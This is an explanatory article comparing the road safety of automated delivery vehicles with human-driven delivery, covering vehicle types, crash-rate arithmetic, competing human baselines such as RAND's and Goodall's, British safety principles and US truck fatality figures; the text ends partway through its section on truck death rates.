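# Comparing the road risk of automated and human-driven delivery

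## What is being compared

Automated delivery is the transport of goods by road vehicles that drive themselves. These range from knee-high robots that carry meals along the pavement to tractor-trailers that haul freight between cities, and companies now run both kinds for paying customers. People still drive nearly all of the vehicles that bring goods to shops and homes, and some of those vehicles are involved in fatal crashes. The usual argument for automation is that a system that cannot be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone will crash less often than a person. To test that argument, researchers have to compare the records of automated vehicles and human drivers. The result depends a good deal on which vehicles they match, how they count the miles, and whose injuries they include.

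### The vehicles

A parcel usually changes vehicles several times on its way to the customer. A tractor-trailer takes it from one warehouse to another, a box truck (a truck with its cab and cargo box on one frame) may carry it on to a depot or a shop, and a parcel van takes it to the door. Couriers collect restaurant meals and small grocery orders by car, moped or bicycle and deliver one or a few at a time. Human-driven delivery therefore includes some of the heaviest vehicles on the road and some of the lightest. A tractor-trailer at the general US interstate limit of 80,000 pounds weighs several hundred times as much as a courier and a bicycle together.

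On the automated side, pavement robots (sidewalk robots in American usage) keep mostly to footways and crossings. Occupantless delivery vehicles use the road and are designed to carry goods with no driver or passenger aboard. Automated driving systems are also added to ordinary cars, vans and heavy trucks. *Study of Road Autonomous Delivery Robots and Their Potential Effects* (Jennings and Figliozzi, 2020) lists the specifications of three American prototypes as of June 2019. The table uses its figures for Nuro, AutoX and Udelv, and its assumption that a conventional van holds 200 parcels. The other entries are round numbers, given as a rough guide.

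| Vehicle | Weight | Speed | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle or electric bicycle | 15–30 kg, plus rider | 10–20 mph | One or a few meals |
| Moped | About 100 kg, plus rider | Up to about 30 mph | A box of meals or small parcels |
| Courier's own car | 1,200–2,000 kg | Ordinary traffic speeds | A boot and back seat of parcels |
| Parcel van | 2,000–4,500 kg | Ordinary traffic speeds | About 200 parcels |
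| Box truck | Up to about 12,000 kg loaded | Ordinary traffic speeds | Several tonnes |
| Tractor-trailer | Up to about 36,000 kg loaded | 55–70 mph on highways | About 20 tonnes |
| Pavement robot | Roughly 35–100 kg | Walking to running pace | One or a few bags |
| Small occupantless delivery vehicle (Nuro) | 680 kg | Up to 35 mph | 110 kg, or about 40 parcels |
| Car with an automated driving system (AutoX) | 1,769 kg | Up to 80 mph | 0.31 m³ |
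| Van with an automated driving system (Udelv) | 1,890 kg | Up to 60 mph | 590 kg in 32 compartments |
| Driverless heavy truck | As tractor-trailer | As tractor-trailer | As tractor-trailer |

Only the small occupantless vehicle is shaped very differently from the vehicles people drive on the road. Nuro's prototype was about as long as a small American car and, at 3 feet, about half as wide. Nuro says the narrow body helps the vehicle share the road with cyclists, and it put an airbag on the outside to protect pedestrians. The company has since shifted from delivery robots to licensing its driving technology, but others have adopted the format. The London manufacturer Minimal, for example, has shown a road-going robot with 0.8 m³ of cargo space, and Musa (2026), in *Minimal unveils autonomous delivery ‘Bot’ alongside US expansion*, reports that road trials will start in the second quarter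 of 2027.

The other road-going types have nearly the same body as human-driven vehicles. Udelv's vehicle was a Ford Transit Connect with lockers in the back, and AutoX's was a Lincoln saloon. Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, buys standard International tractors and pays a contractor to retrofit them, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). If such a truck strikes a car at 60 mph, the people in the car fare no better than if a person had been driving the truck. Automated driving can benefit them only by avoiding the crash or reducing its speed.

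Fleet sizes in late 2026 vary widely. The Chinese company Neolix, which makes small occupantless vans, claims to have more than 30,000 of them in over 320 cities and to have driven 260 million kilometres (about 160 million miles) in total (Browning, 2026, *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*). *Zelos Secures Singapore's First RoboVan Commercial Operating License* (Sia, 2026), based on the company's own announcement, reports that its rival Zelos has won Singapore's first commercial licence for such vans and that its partners there include the grocer FairPrice, SingPost and DHL. Serve Robotics has over 2,000 robots on American pavements, working for more than 4,000 restaurants, according to a machine-written brief from DoNews, *Serve Robotics与Grubhub合作启动三城机器人配送* (2026). Waymo, the prominent operator of driverless cars, mainly carries people. It provided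 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Driverless heavy trucks are far scarcer. Aurora had 25 trucks operating in July, for carriers such as Hirschbach Motor Lines, and expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Kodiak, a competitor, has put its system into 35 of Atlas Energy Solutions' trucks and runs trucks for Atlas in the Permian Basin oilfields with nobody in the cab, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

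Automated delivery still needs people to load the goods, unload them and hand them over, as Browning points out. Jennings and Figliozzi assumed that customers would collect the goods themselves, after confirming on a smartphone that they could meet the vehicle at an agreed spot. Comparisons of road risk normally leave out couriers' back strains and falls on stairs, as well as the customer's walk to the kerb.

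### Level 4 and operating conditions

The automated vehicles compared here are Level 4 on the scale set by the standards body SAE International, which runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere in any conditions. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues define a Level 4 system as one that performs the entire driving task and the fallback "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". If a sensor fails or the road ahead floods, for example, the system itself must bring the vehicle to a safe state, such as by pulling over. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take the wheel. Many human-driven vans also have some automation, such as automatic emergency braking.

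That definition determines which crashes belong in the comparison. Researchers evaluate an airbag by looking at frontal crashes because it is designed for them. A Level 4 system does all the driving, so Scanlon and colleagues argue that its evaluation has to include every kind of crash. The five researchers work for Waymo and so have a stake in how people judge such systems, but this argument gives the company no obvious advantage.

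A crash that an observer in the cab prevents never enters the record, so judging how an automated truck performs alone requires knowing how often the observer stepped in. Kodiak's trucks between Dallas and Houston still carry an observer, who the company says has not needed to take control. Kodiak intends to remove the observer by the end of 2026. Aurora began driverless freight runs in the spring of 2025, and within weeks the truck maker Paccar asked for observers to return to the cabs of its vehicles. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, reports that Aurora's trucks had covered more than half a million miles "in autonomous mode" by September 2026, but those miles cannot all be assumed to have been driven with an empty cab.

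A Level 4 system, unlike a Level 5 system, drives only within set operating conditions: the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather that its developer or a regulator allows (engineers call this the operational design domain). These conditions can be very narrow. *Zelos begins six-month RoboVan public-road trial in Malaysia* (Monika, 2026) describes a trial route of about 22 kilometres in the town of Cyberjaya. Nuro's 2019 vehicle could not use freeways, and in its test for a Kroger grocery store in Phoenix it stayed within a mile of the store. Kodiak's planned service follows 219 miles of Interstate 45, plus the surface streets at either end. Jennings and Figliozzi assumed Level 5 in their model of delivery costs, a reasonable simplification for their purpose, but no fleet described here operates at that level. A crash record is evidence about the operating conditions it came from, so a year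 without crashes on an interstate provides very little evidence about the safety of parcel vans on a city's side streets.

### Miles and rates

A fleet that drives more will crash more, other things being equal, so a raw count of crashes is of little use. The standard remedy is to divide the number of crashes by vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the total distance that all the vehicles in a group drive. VMT includes miles driven without passengers, since an empty vehicle can still hit a pedestrian. According to Hubbard, nearly half of the miles that Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger.

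Mileage data are often harder to find than crash data. In the United States, the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but Scanlon and colleagues note that it does not require them to report vehicle miles traveled, so crash rates cannot be calculated from those reports alone. Some companies publish hours instead. Kodiak, for example, reports more than 40,000 hours for its work with Atlas, which cannot be converted to miles without an average speed.

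With both numbers in hand, the sums are short. The fatality rate is the number of people killed per 100 million vehicle miles. For all US traffic in 2024, with 39,345 deaths over 3.3 trillion miles:

39,345 ÷ 33,000 hundred-millions of miles ≈ 1.19

Scanlon and colleagues give 1.20, and the small gap is what one would expect from rounding the mileage to 3.3 trillion.

The crashed-vehicle rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million vehicle miles, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose that the vehicles in a town drive 10 million miles in a year and have 20 crashes between two vehicles and 5 crashes with only one. That makes 25 crashes but 45 crashed vehicles:

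45 ÷ 10 million miles = 4.5 per million miles

A company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashed, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too. Dividing the number of crashes by miles instead gives 2.5 for human drivers, which makes them look nearly twice as safe as they are.

The rate ratio is the automated rate divided by the human rate. If an automated fleet in the same town has 1.44 crashed vehicles per million miles:

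1.44 ÷ 4.5 = 0.32

A ratio below 1 means the automated fleet has a lower rate than the human drivers, so at a ratio of 0.32 its rate is 68% lower. The ratio applies only to the outcome used to calculate it. A ratio of 0.32 for crashed vehicles does not imply 0.32 for deaths, since most crashes are minor and the mix of minor and severe crashes may differ between the two groups.

### From rates to harm

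A rate is still not an amount of harm. To get from one to the other takes a multiplication:

expected harm = miles driven × harm per mile

"Expected" has its statistical sense here, the average over many repetitions, and the actual count in any one year will scatter around it. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, for instance, half a million miles of driving gives an expected 0.006 deaths. (That rate covers all traffic, so it is only a rough guide for heavy trucks.)

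Suppose human-driven delivery vans in a city cover 10 million miles a year and injure 2 people per million miles, or 20 people a year. A company offers to replace them with automated vans that injure half as many people per mile. If the automated vans drive the same 10 million miles, the expected number of people injured falls to 10 a year.

The claimed rate may be wrong for this city. The company may have measured it on wide suburban roads in dry weather, while the human figure comes from every street in every season. The ratio of 0.5 would then reflect both the driving system and easier driving conditions, and a reader couldn't tell from it alone that the true figure downtown could be 0.4 or 1.1.

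The comparison also depends on who counts as harmed. Suppose that 6 of the 20 injured people were the van drivers themselves. With nobody aboard, the expected number drops to 14 even if the automated vans drive no better than the people did. That reduction is real, but it comes from removing the driver, so a study that counted only people outside the vehicle would miss it. Who gets hurt also varies with the type of vehicle. When a moped hits a car, the courier is more likely to be hurt, but when a tractor-trailer hits a car, the people in the car are. Replacing mopeds with pavement robots would therefore spare different people from injury than replacing human-driven trucks with driverless ones.

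Automation may also change the number of miles driven. If the automated vans in the invented city drive 25 million miles instead of 10 million, at half the old injury rate, they injure 25 people a year, five more than the human drivers did. A fleet that takes over all the work reduces harm only if its miles stay below the old miles divided by the rate ratio. That limit is twice the old mileage at a ratio of 0.5 and about three times at 0.32. This is a practical concern for delivery because many of the automated vehicles are small. A load of 200 parcels that leaves the depot in one conventional van would fill seven of Udelv's, each making its own trip out and back. Jennings and Figliozzi found that automated vans could cut the cost of a delivery in many scenarios, but in every scenario they drove more miles per customer.

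Substitutive risk is the risk from automated miles that replace miles a person would have driven, so the natural comparison is the human driver's rate. Additive risk is the risk from automated miles that nobody would otherwise have driven, so even a very low rate adds to the harm on the road.

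## Choosing the baseline: drivers as they are, careful drivers, or the best alternative

A rate ratio divides the automated rate by a human rate, and researchers disagree about which human rate to use. The status quo baseline is the harm that current human drivers do, including the drunk, tired and distracted ones. The careful-driver baseline is the estimated harm that sober, rested and attentive drivers would do. A third baseline is the best alternative to automation, such as human-driven vans with automatic braking and speed limiters. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. If automated vans crash at 0.8 times the average human rate, and careful drivers crash at two-thirds of it, the vans' crash rate is 20% lower than the average driver's but 20% higher than the careful driver's.

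### The case for drivers as they are

Someone waiting at a kerb is already at risk from human drivers. Vans and trucks pass a metre or two away at 30 mph, and any of their drivers may be tired or looking at a phone. Traffic killed about 108 people a day in the United States in 2024, according to Scanlon and colleagues. If an automated van replaces a human-driven one, its effect on the person at the kerb is the difference between the two risks. A city that refuses the automated van keeps the risk from the human-driven one.

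Delaying automated vans can therefore also lead to injuries. Suppose that human-driven vans injure 20 people a year in a city and that automated vans, driving the same miles, would injure 16. If the regulator keeps the automated vans out for five years while their makers improve them, vans injure 100 people in that time instead of 80. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the 20 people who would have escaped injury, whereas anyone an automated van hits can be identified and will probably hire a lawyer.

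Airbags are the usual precedent. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that airbag deployments had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and a US government estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Some early designs endangered certain occupants, and engineers corrected them after the airbags were already in cars. A rule that an airbag must never kill anyone would have kept those designs off the market and prevented most of the benefit. However, people who cite airbags already know that they saved far more lives than they took, while a regulator assessing a new automated van doesn't yet know whether it will do the same.

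Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving adopted a version of this baseline in 2017. Its second rule allows automated systems to be licensed only if they promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks" (quoted in the law blog post *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough*, 2019). Engineers now call this "positive risk balance". The commission treated it as a minimum, and the same rule puts the protection of individuals above other utilitarian considerations.

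### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known attempt to quantify the effects of delaying automated cars is *The Enemy of Good*, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in November 2017. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

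The model's documentation, Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), describes a fairly simple calculation. The user supplies the assumptions: how fast total driving grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when automated cars arrive and how far they spread, whether they make people drive more, how safe they are at first and later on, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then estimates each year's deaths with and without automated cars. In outline:

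lives saved in a year = deaths without automated cars − (human miles × human rate + automated miles × automated rate)

The formula helps explain why early arrival does so well. New cars spread slowly, so they drive few of the miles while they are least safe. At 2% of all miles, cars that are 10% safer than average cut total deaths by 0.2%, and cars that are 50% more dangerous would add only 1%.

RAND's own summary, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), sets out two of the futures in detail.

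| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives. Kalra and Groves modeled 500 futures, and introducing automated vehicles early saved more lives than waiting over the long term in all of them and over the short term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the saving at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

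Much of the gap in the table depends on RAND's assumption that cars improve by driving a great many miles on public roads. The early cars are therefore nearly perfect by 2035, five years before the late ones go on sale, and a strict rule delays the good cars as well as the mediocre ones. If developers could build nearly perfect cars by 2035 with small test fleets and simulation, a strict rule would cause fewer additional deaths, but it would still cause some because the cars would start to spread later.

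Neither scenario happened. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and Scanlon and colleagues note that Level 4 systems operate mainly in commercial fleets. RAND's totals are for consumer cars, so they can't be applied to delivery vans. Kalra and Groves say their model does not predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve.

Kalra did not recommend the 10% rule either. She said that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was then co-founder and president of Nuro, the delivery-robot company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

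### Goodall's model driver

Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that an automated vehicle crashing as often as the average person is statistically "somewhere between drunk and sober". To set a higher bar, he estimated how often a sober, rested, attentive and cautious "model driver" crashes.

Police reports can't supply that number because they leave out careful driving that ended without a crash. Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, instead used a naturalistic driving study, in which cameras and sensors record people's everyday driving. The study followed more than 3,500 American drivers over three years and 30 million miles. Analysts checked 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of uneventful driving for signs of error and impairment.

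Model driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes. The published results did not give its share of all driving, so Goodall worked that out from distraction. Distracted driving made up 68.3% of the crashes and 51.93% of the samples, and it was twice as risky as model driving:

(0.683 ÷ 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 ÷ model share) = 2

model share ≈ 0.187

People drove in this exemplary way 18.7% of the time and had 12.3% of their crashes while doing it. Driving as a whole is therefore about 1.5 times as risky as exemplary driving (0.187 ÷ 0.123). An earlier analysis put the overall rate at 20.2 crashes per million miles, weighted to match the ages of US drivers. Dividing by 1.5 gives about 13.5 for exemplary driving. Goodall made the same calculation for each aspect of exemplary driving separately.

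| Driving | Crashes per 100 million miles | Compared with all driving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,020 | – |
| Sober | 2,010 | 0.5% lower |
| Rested | 2,007 | 0.6% lower |
| Not impaired | 1,954 | 3% lower |
| Cautious | 1,479 | 27% lower |
| Attentive | 1,350 | 33% lower |
| Model (all of these) | 1,347 | 33% lower |

Counting only sober drivers hardly changes the total crash rate, because people drive drunk for a small share of their miles and the study counted every contact, including low-speed ones that did no damage. The fatality rate changes much more. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says in his slides that 28% of road deaths involve driving under the influence, 26% involve speeding and 9% involve distraction (Koopman, 2024). If people drove drunk for 1% of miles, an invented figure, the fatality rate for sober driving would be 0.72 ÷ 0.99,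 or about 0.73 times the average. That is a 27% reduction, compared with half a percent for crashes of all kinds.

Goodall nevertheless applies his 33% to injuries and deaths as well as crashes, which is the weakest part of the benchmark. A careful-driver baseline for deaths needs its own calculation that gives much more weight to alcohol and speed. A baseline for delivery also needs data from different drivers, because the people in the study were volunteers in their own vehicles. People with a child in the back seat crashed at half the model driver's rate, so the model driver is not the best human driver.

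A driver can also be attentive without being careful. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, discusses the crash of a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica at drop-off time, among double-parked vehicles and visible children. A merely attentive driver reacts fast when a child runs out, while Koopman's careful driver, according to the article, has already slowed down because a child might. The difference matters for parcel vans because they spend much of their day on residential streets.

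### The British standard

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses two baselines. Under section 1, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", which leaves open what is acceptable. Section 2 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for deciding this. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

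The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) in June 2026. Under the draft, automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department rejected the average driver as the standard because the average includes people who have the skill but don't always take care, and people who are drunk or distracted. It rejected a higher standard because nobody has defined one, a planned United Nations regulation uses the same careful driver, and extra requirements would delay the vehicles and their benefits. RAND made the same argument about delay to defend its 10% bar, which is less strict. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

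The draft contains no numerical target. The department says that British fleets are too small to produce statistically significant crash rates soon, and that crash totals arrive too late for a decision made before a vehicle goes into service. Examiners would instead assess how the vehicle handles hazards, traffic rules, other road users and changing road conditions. The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. This assumption is plausible but unproven, and it should be tested through the annual monitoring that the Act requires.

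Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* sets a much higher bar, requiring roughly a tenfold improvement overall and performance no worse than people's in any set of operating conditions. It cites the more than 40,000 deaths that human driving caused in the United States in 2023 as a reason to doubt the "competent and careful" standard. But that total covers all drivers, and careful ones would have caused fewer deaths, so it is mainly evidence against the average-driver standard. The requirement for each set of operating conditions is more useful for delivery, since it would stop a company from offsetting dangerous driving on side streets with safe miles on an interstate.

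### The best alternative

Comparing automation only with human drivers, careful or not, leaves out changes other than who drives. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that governments should look for the most cost-effective way to prevent deaths, which may not be automation. His alternatives include technology that limits drivers' ability to speed, size limits on SUVs and pickups, roundabouts, protected cycle lanes and traffic cameras. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis. Their record is good evidence for slower traffic and better streets, but it doesn't show what automation would add.

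For a delivery fleet, the nearest alternative is the same human-driven van fitted with automatic braking and a speed limiter. Suppose these upgrades cost $1 million a year across a city and cut injuries from 20 to 15, while automated vans cost $10 million a year and cut injuries from 20 to 10. Automation then prevents 10 injuries at $1 million each compared with the current vans. It prevents only 5 more injuries than the upgrades would, for an extra $9 million, or $1.8 million each.

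The calculation matters much less if automated vans save their owner enough in wages to cover their cost, as they might according to some delivery models, because the company is then not drawing on anyone's road safety budget. It still matters where a city is asked for subsidies, special lanes or staff time.

Cargo bikes are harder to assess because a loaded bicycle endangers other people much less than a van does but leaves the courier exposed. In the US figures that Goodall collected for 2008 to 2017, cyclists died at a rate of 8.65 per 100 million miles travelled, against 0.28 for people in cars. The death rate for couriers may be higher or lower than for cyclists in general, but a comparison that counted only people outside the delivery vehicle would make the bicycle look safer than it is.

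The best alternative also has to be one that someone would adopt. Goodall notes that speed governors and alcohol detection systems already exist, but the United States requires neither in new vehicles. If a regulator rejects automated vans in favour of speed governors that no one will fit, the status quo continues. Zipper accepts that cities can pursue several measures at once, but he worries that the promise of automation will give politicians an excuse to put off the others.

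### Objections to relying on the average

It is fair to include drunk drivers in the human average wherever automation replaces them, because the deaths they cause are among those it could prevent. Automated delivery seldom replaces drunk drivers, since a parcel van on a weekday morning probably has a sober driver more often than a private car does late on a Saturday night. The status quo for delivery is therefore working drivers as they are, including their hurry and long shifts, and a comparison with the all-traffic average may make automated vans look better than they should. Scanlon and colleagues list professional fleets among the possible sources of human data.

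A lower total can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. Goodall imagines automated vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, and doubts that people would accept them even though they save 900 lives overall. In delivery, this shift is easy to miss because automation can remove the driver from the van. If human-driven vans injure 20 people a year, including 6 van drivers, and vans with no one on board injure 16, the total falls by a fifth, but the number of people injured outside the van rises from 14 to 16.

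The shift can also be geographical. In other slides from the same year, Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department took place in the Tenderloin, a poor district. The count alone is weak evidence of unfairness, since robotaxis may have driven more there or firefighters may have had more calls there, but it shows why a citywide rate is not enough.

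One response is to report results separately for each group and district. But human drivers already spread harm unevenly, and a rule against any added risk to any group would let a tiny increase block a large gain in safety. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group of road users. That seems about right, although the draft sets no threshold for what is disproportionate.

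Koopman's main objection concerns negligence. Positive risk balance is the first of his seven requirements, and another is that the vehicle must not drive negligently. Koopman and Widen want vehicles to meet several such criteria at once, so that a good average can't make up for failing one of them. Suppose an automated van runs a red light on a clear morning and hits a child. The company may be able to show that its fleet injures half as many children as human drivers do, but a person who hit a child this way could not escape liability by pointing to twenty years of clean driving. On this view, a court should ask what a reasonable, attentive driver would have done and hold the manufacturer responsible if the machine did worse.

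Zipper describes a real case from San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned underneath, whereas a person driving it would probably have stopped. Fleet averages don't help us judge whether that was acceptable.

The average may still be the right guide to how many automated vans a city should allow. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements of automated vehicles happen in situations that are routine for people. Such a system will often look incompetent when judged crash by crash, because that approach counts its peculiar mistakes but not the crashes it avoids, which never come before a court. Negligence rules can settle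 who pays and what the company must fix, while the injury rate guides the size of the fleet. Koopman's list can include both.

Public tolerance is the remaining difficulty. Goodall reviews Liu and colleagues' survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half of those asked about human drivers would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about automated vehicles would accept 0.028, which is 86% lower. The researchers concluded that people would tolerate automated vehicles that were 75–80% safer than human drivers and broadly accept ones that were 99% safer. But they had given respondents current death rates that were about a quarter of the true US level, which probably lowered the answers. The 0.20 accepted for human drivers is also less than a fifth of the actual US rate for 2018, so the answers reflect the risk people would like more than the risk they already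 tolerate.

In another survey that Goodall reviews, Nees asked 504 Americans how automated vehicles should rank among human drivers. 81% thought themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted a vehicle in the 95th to 99th percentile. Nobody can yet convert that ranking into a crash rate, because most drivers crash too rarely to be ranked.

A passenger accepts the risk of a driverless car in return for a ride, but a pedestrian beside a delivery van has not agreed to any risk. This is equally true when a person is driving the van, so it's a reason to reduce both risks and a poor reason to prefer the larger one. Low tolerance of the risk from automated vehicles does have practical consequences, as Kalra warned. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, after the dragging crash and a fine from regulators who found that the company had not been fully truthful about it. Explaining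 what a standard means may help a little. In workshops for the Department for Transport, participants were more accepting of "careful and competent" once they understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver meets.

### Which baseline for which decision

Scanlon and colleagues, writing for Waymo, separate "status quo" questions, about how a fleet compares with the drivers now on the road, from questions about what people should expect of it, for example that it do at least as well as an unimpaired driver. Benchmarks such as Goodall's or insurance records for newer cars address the second kind of question, and the Waymo researchers call them secondary. Waymo benefits from this ranking because the status quo is the easier test, and the company would rather face that one. But the researchers are right that a city can learn how many injuries a fleet prevents only by comparing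 it with the drivers now on the road.

A transport authority deciding whether a fleet may grow should therefore use the drivers the fleet replaces as the baseline, with separate figures for people inside and outside the vehicles. If the fleet's rate ratio is 0.8, each human-driven mile it replaces means 20% less expected harm, and keeping the fleet off the road forgoes that reduction. Whether the remaining harm is acceptable is a separate judgement, because the ratio only compares the fleet with human drivers. Per-mile figures can also mislead if travel changes. Joseph Young of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, told Zipper that fewer train trips and more road miles could affect the overall benefit.

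An agency approving a new driving system has no crash record to judge it by, but it can check whether the vehicle slows near a school or gives a cyclist room. It therefore needs the careful driver as its baseline. So does a court deciding whether a particular crash was the manufacturer's fault. The fleet at 0.8 may well fail to meet this baseline, since Goodall's model driver is at 0.67. The authority could reasonably let the fleet keep running while requiring its maker to improve it.

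A council with a fixed sum to spend on road safety, or a retailer choosing its next hundred vans, should compare automation with the best alternative the same money could buy. If nobody would otherwise have driven a delivery, the baseline should be one fewer vehicle on the road rather than a human driver.

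## The harm done by human-driven delivery today

To compare an automated fleet with the drivers it replaces, an authority needs to know how often those drivers kill and injure people. That figure is easy to find for road traffic as a whole, but nobody publishes one for delivery. Researchers have to estimate it from counts of trucks, vans and injured workers, which partly overlap and leave large gaps.

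### Deaths on all roads

Traffic crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's first estimate was 39,345 deaths. Crashes also injured about 2.42 million people, roughly 62 for every death.

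The rate has dropped since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10, the second lowest on record after 1.08 in 2014. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The full-year rate will probably be higher, because the second half of the year has been deadlier per mile than the first in every year since 2014.

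A change in the human death rate can change the comparison even when the automated fleet's rate stays the same. Suppose a fleet has 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles. Its rate ratio is 0.40 against the human drivers of 2021, when the national rate was 1.38, and 0.50 against those of 2025. Companies that compare a new automated figure with an old human one therefore overstate their safety advantage a little more each year that human driving improves.

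The death toll also depends on how a traffic death is defined. The non-profit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 18,460 deaths for the same six months, 10% more than NHTSA does. NHTSA counts deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road, while the council counts deaths within a year and includes crashes off the public road. Delivery vehicles spend a lot of time in driveways, car parks and loading yards, so the council's total may include deaths that NHTSA's omits, such as a child killed by a reversing van.

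Great Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet that halved the present US rate would only roughly match today's British rate, although part of the gap between the countries comes from the roads rather than the drivers.

Crashes involving a driver over the usual US alcohol limit accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024. But among drivers in fatal crashes, 25% of those in cars were over the limit, compared with 12% of those in vans, a category that includes family minivans, and 4% of those in large trucks. Leaving out every alcohol-related death lowers the national rate from 1.19 to 0.83. A fair baseline for delivery probably lies between these two rates, since a sober courier can still be hit by a drunk driver.

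### Vehicle type and errand

US crash records seldom show whether a van was carrying parcels, a plumber's tools or somebody's furniture, which is harder for a police officer to tell at the scene than the van's model. Aimee Cox, who led a study of van crashes at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), says in Streetsblog USA's *The E-Commerce Explosion is Making Roads More Dangerous* that her data did not show how the vans were being used. IIHS also defines commercial vehicles by the type of vehicle, as purpose-built ones such as cargo vans, its vice president David Kidd explains in WTOP's *Push to make work trucks, cargo vans as safe as personal vehicles*.

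Counting by vehicle type therefore includes some drivers who don't make deliveries, such as electricians and people who live in their vans, and leaves out people who deliver meals in ordinary cars. Nobody knows whether these two errors roughly cancel out. Police in Great Britain record whether a driver was travelling for work, which helps, but the record doesn't separate couriers from electricians.

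NHTSA's weight classes also group very different vehicles together. Its "large trucks" are all trucks, commercial or not, with a gross vehicle weight rating (the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded) above 10,000 pounds. A heavy-duty pickup such as the Ford F350 can exceed that limit, so it can be counted with tractor-trailers that may weigh eight times as much. Most parcel vans are rated just below the limit and count as "light trucks", along with SUVs and lighter pickups.

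### Trucks

In 2023, 6,535 people died in US crashes involving heavy or medium trucks or light vans, 16% of all road deaths (Kidd, 2026, *Let's prioritize safety in the vehicles that power our economy*). Most of them died in large-truck crashes, which killed 5,478 people that year and 5,340 in 2024, according to NHTSA.

| People in large-truck crashes, 2024 | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Truck occupants, single-vehicle crashes | 560 | 14,652 |
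| Truck occupants, multi-vehicle crashes | 360 | 26,802 |
| Occupants of other vehicles | 3,753 | 116,475 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and others on foot | 667 | 3,273 |
| Total | 5,340 | 161,201 |

About 83% of the people killed were outside the truck. If every cab had been empty but the same crashes had happened, at most 920 fewer people would have died, so the case for driverless trucks depends mainly on whether they hit fewer cars.

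Large trucks drive about a tenth of US vehicle miles, or roughly 330 billion a year. That gives a usable rate:

5,340 ÷ 3,300 hundred-millions of miles ≈ 1.6

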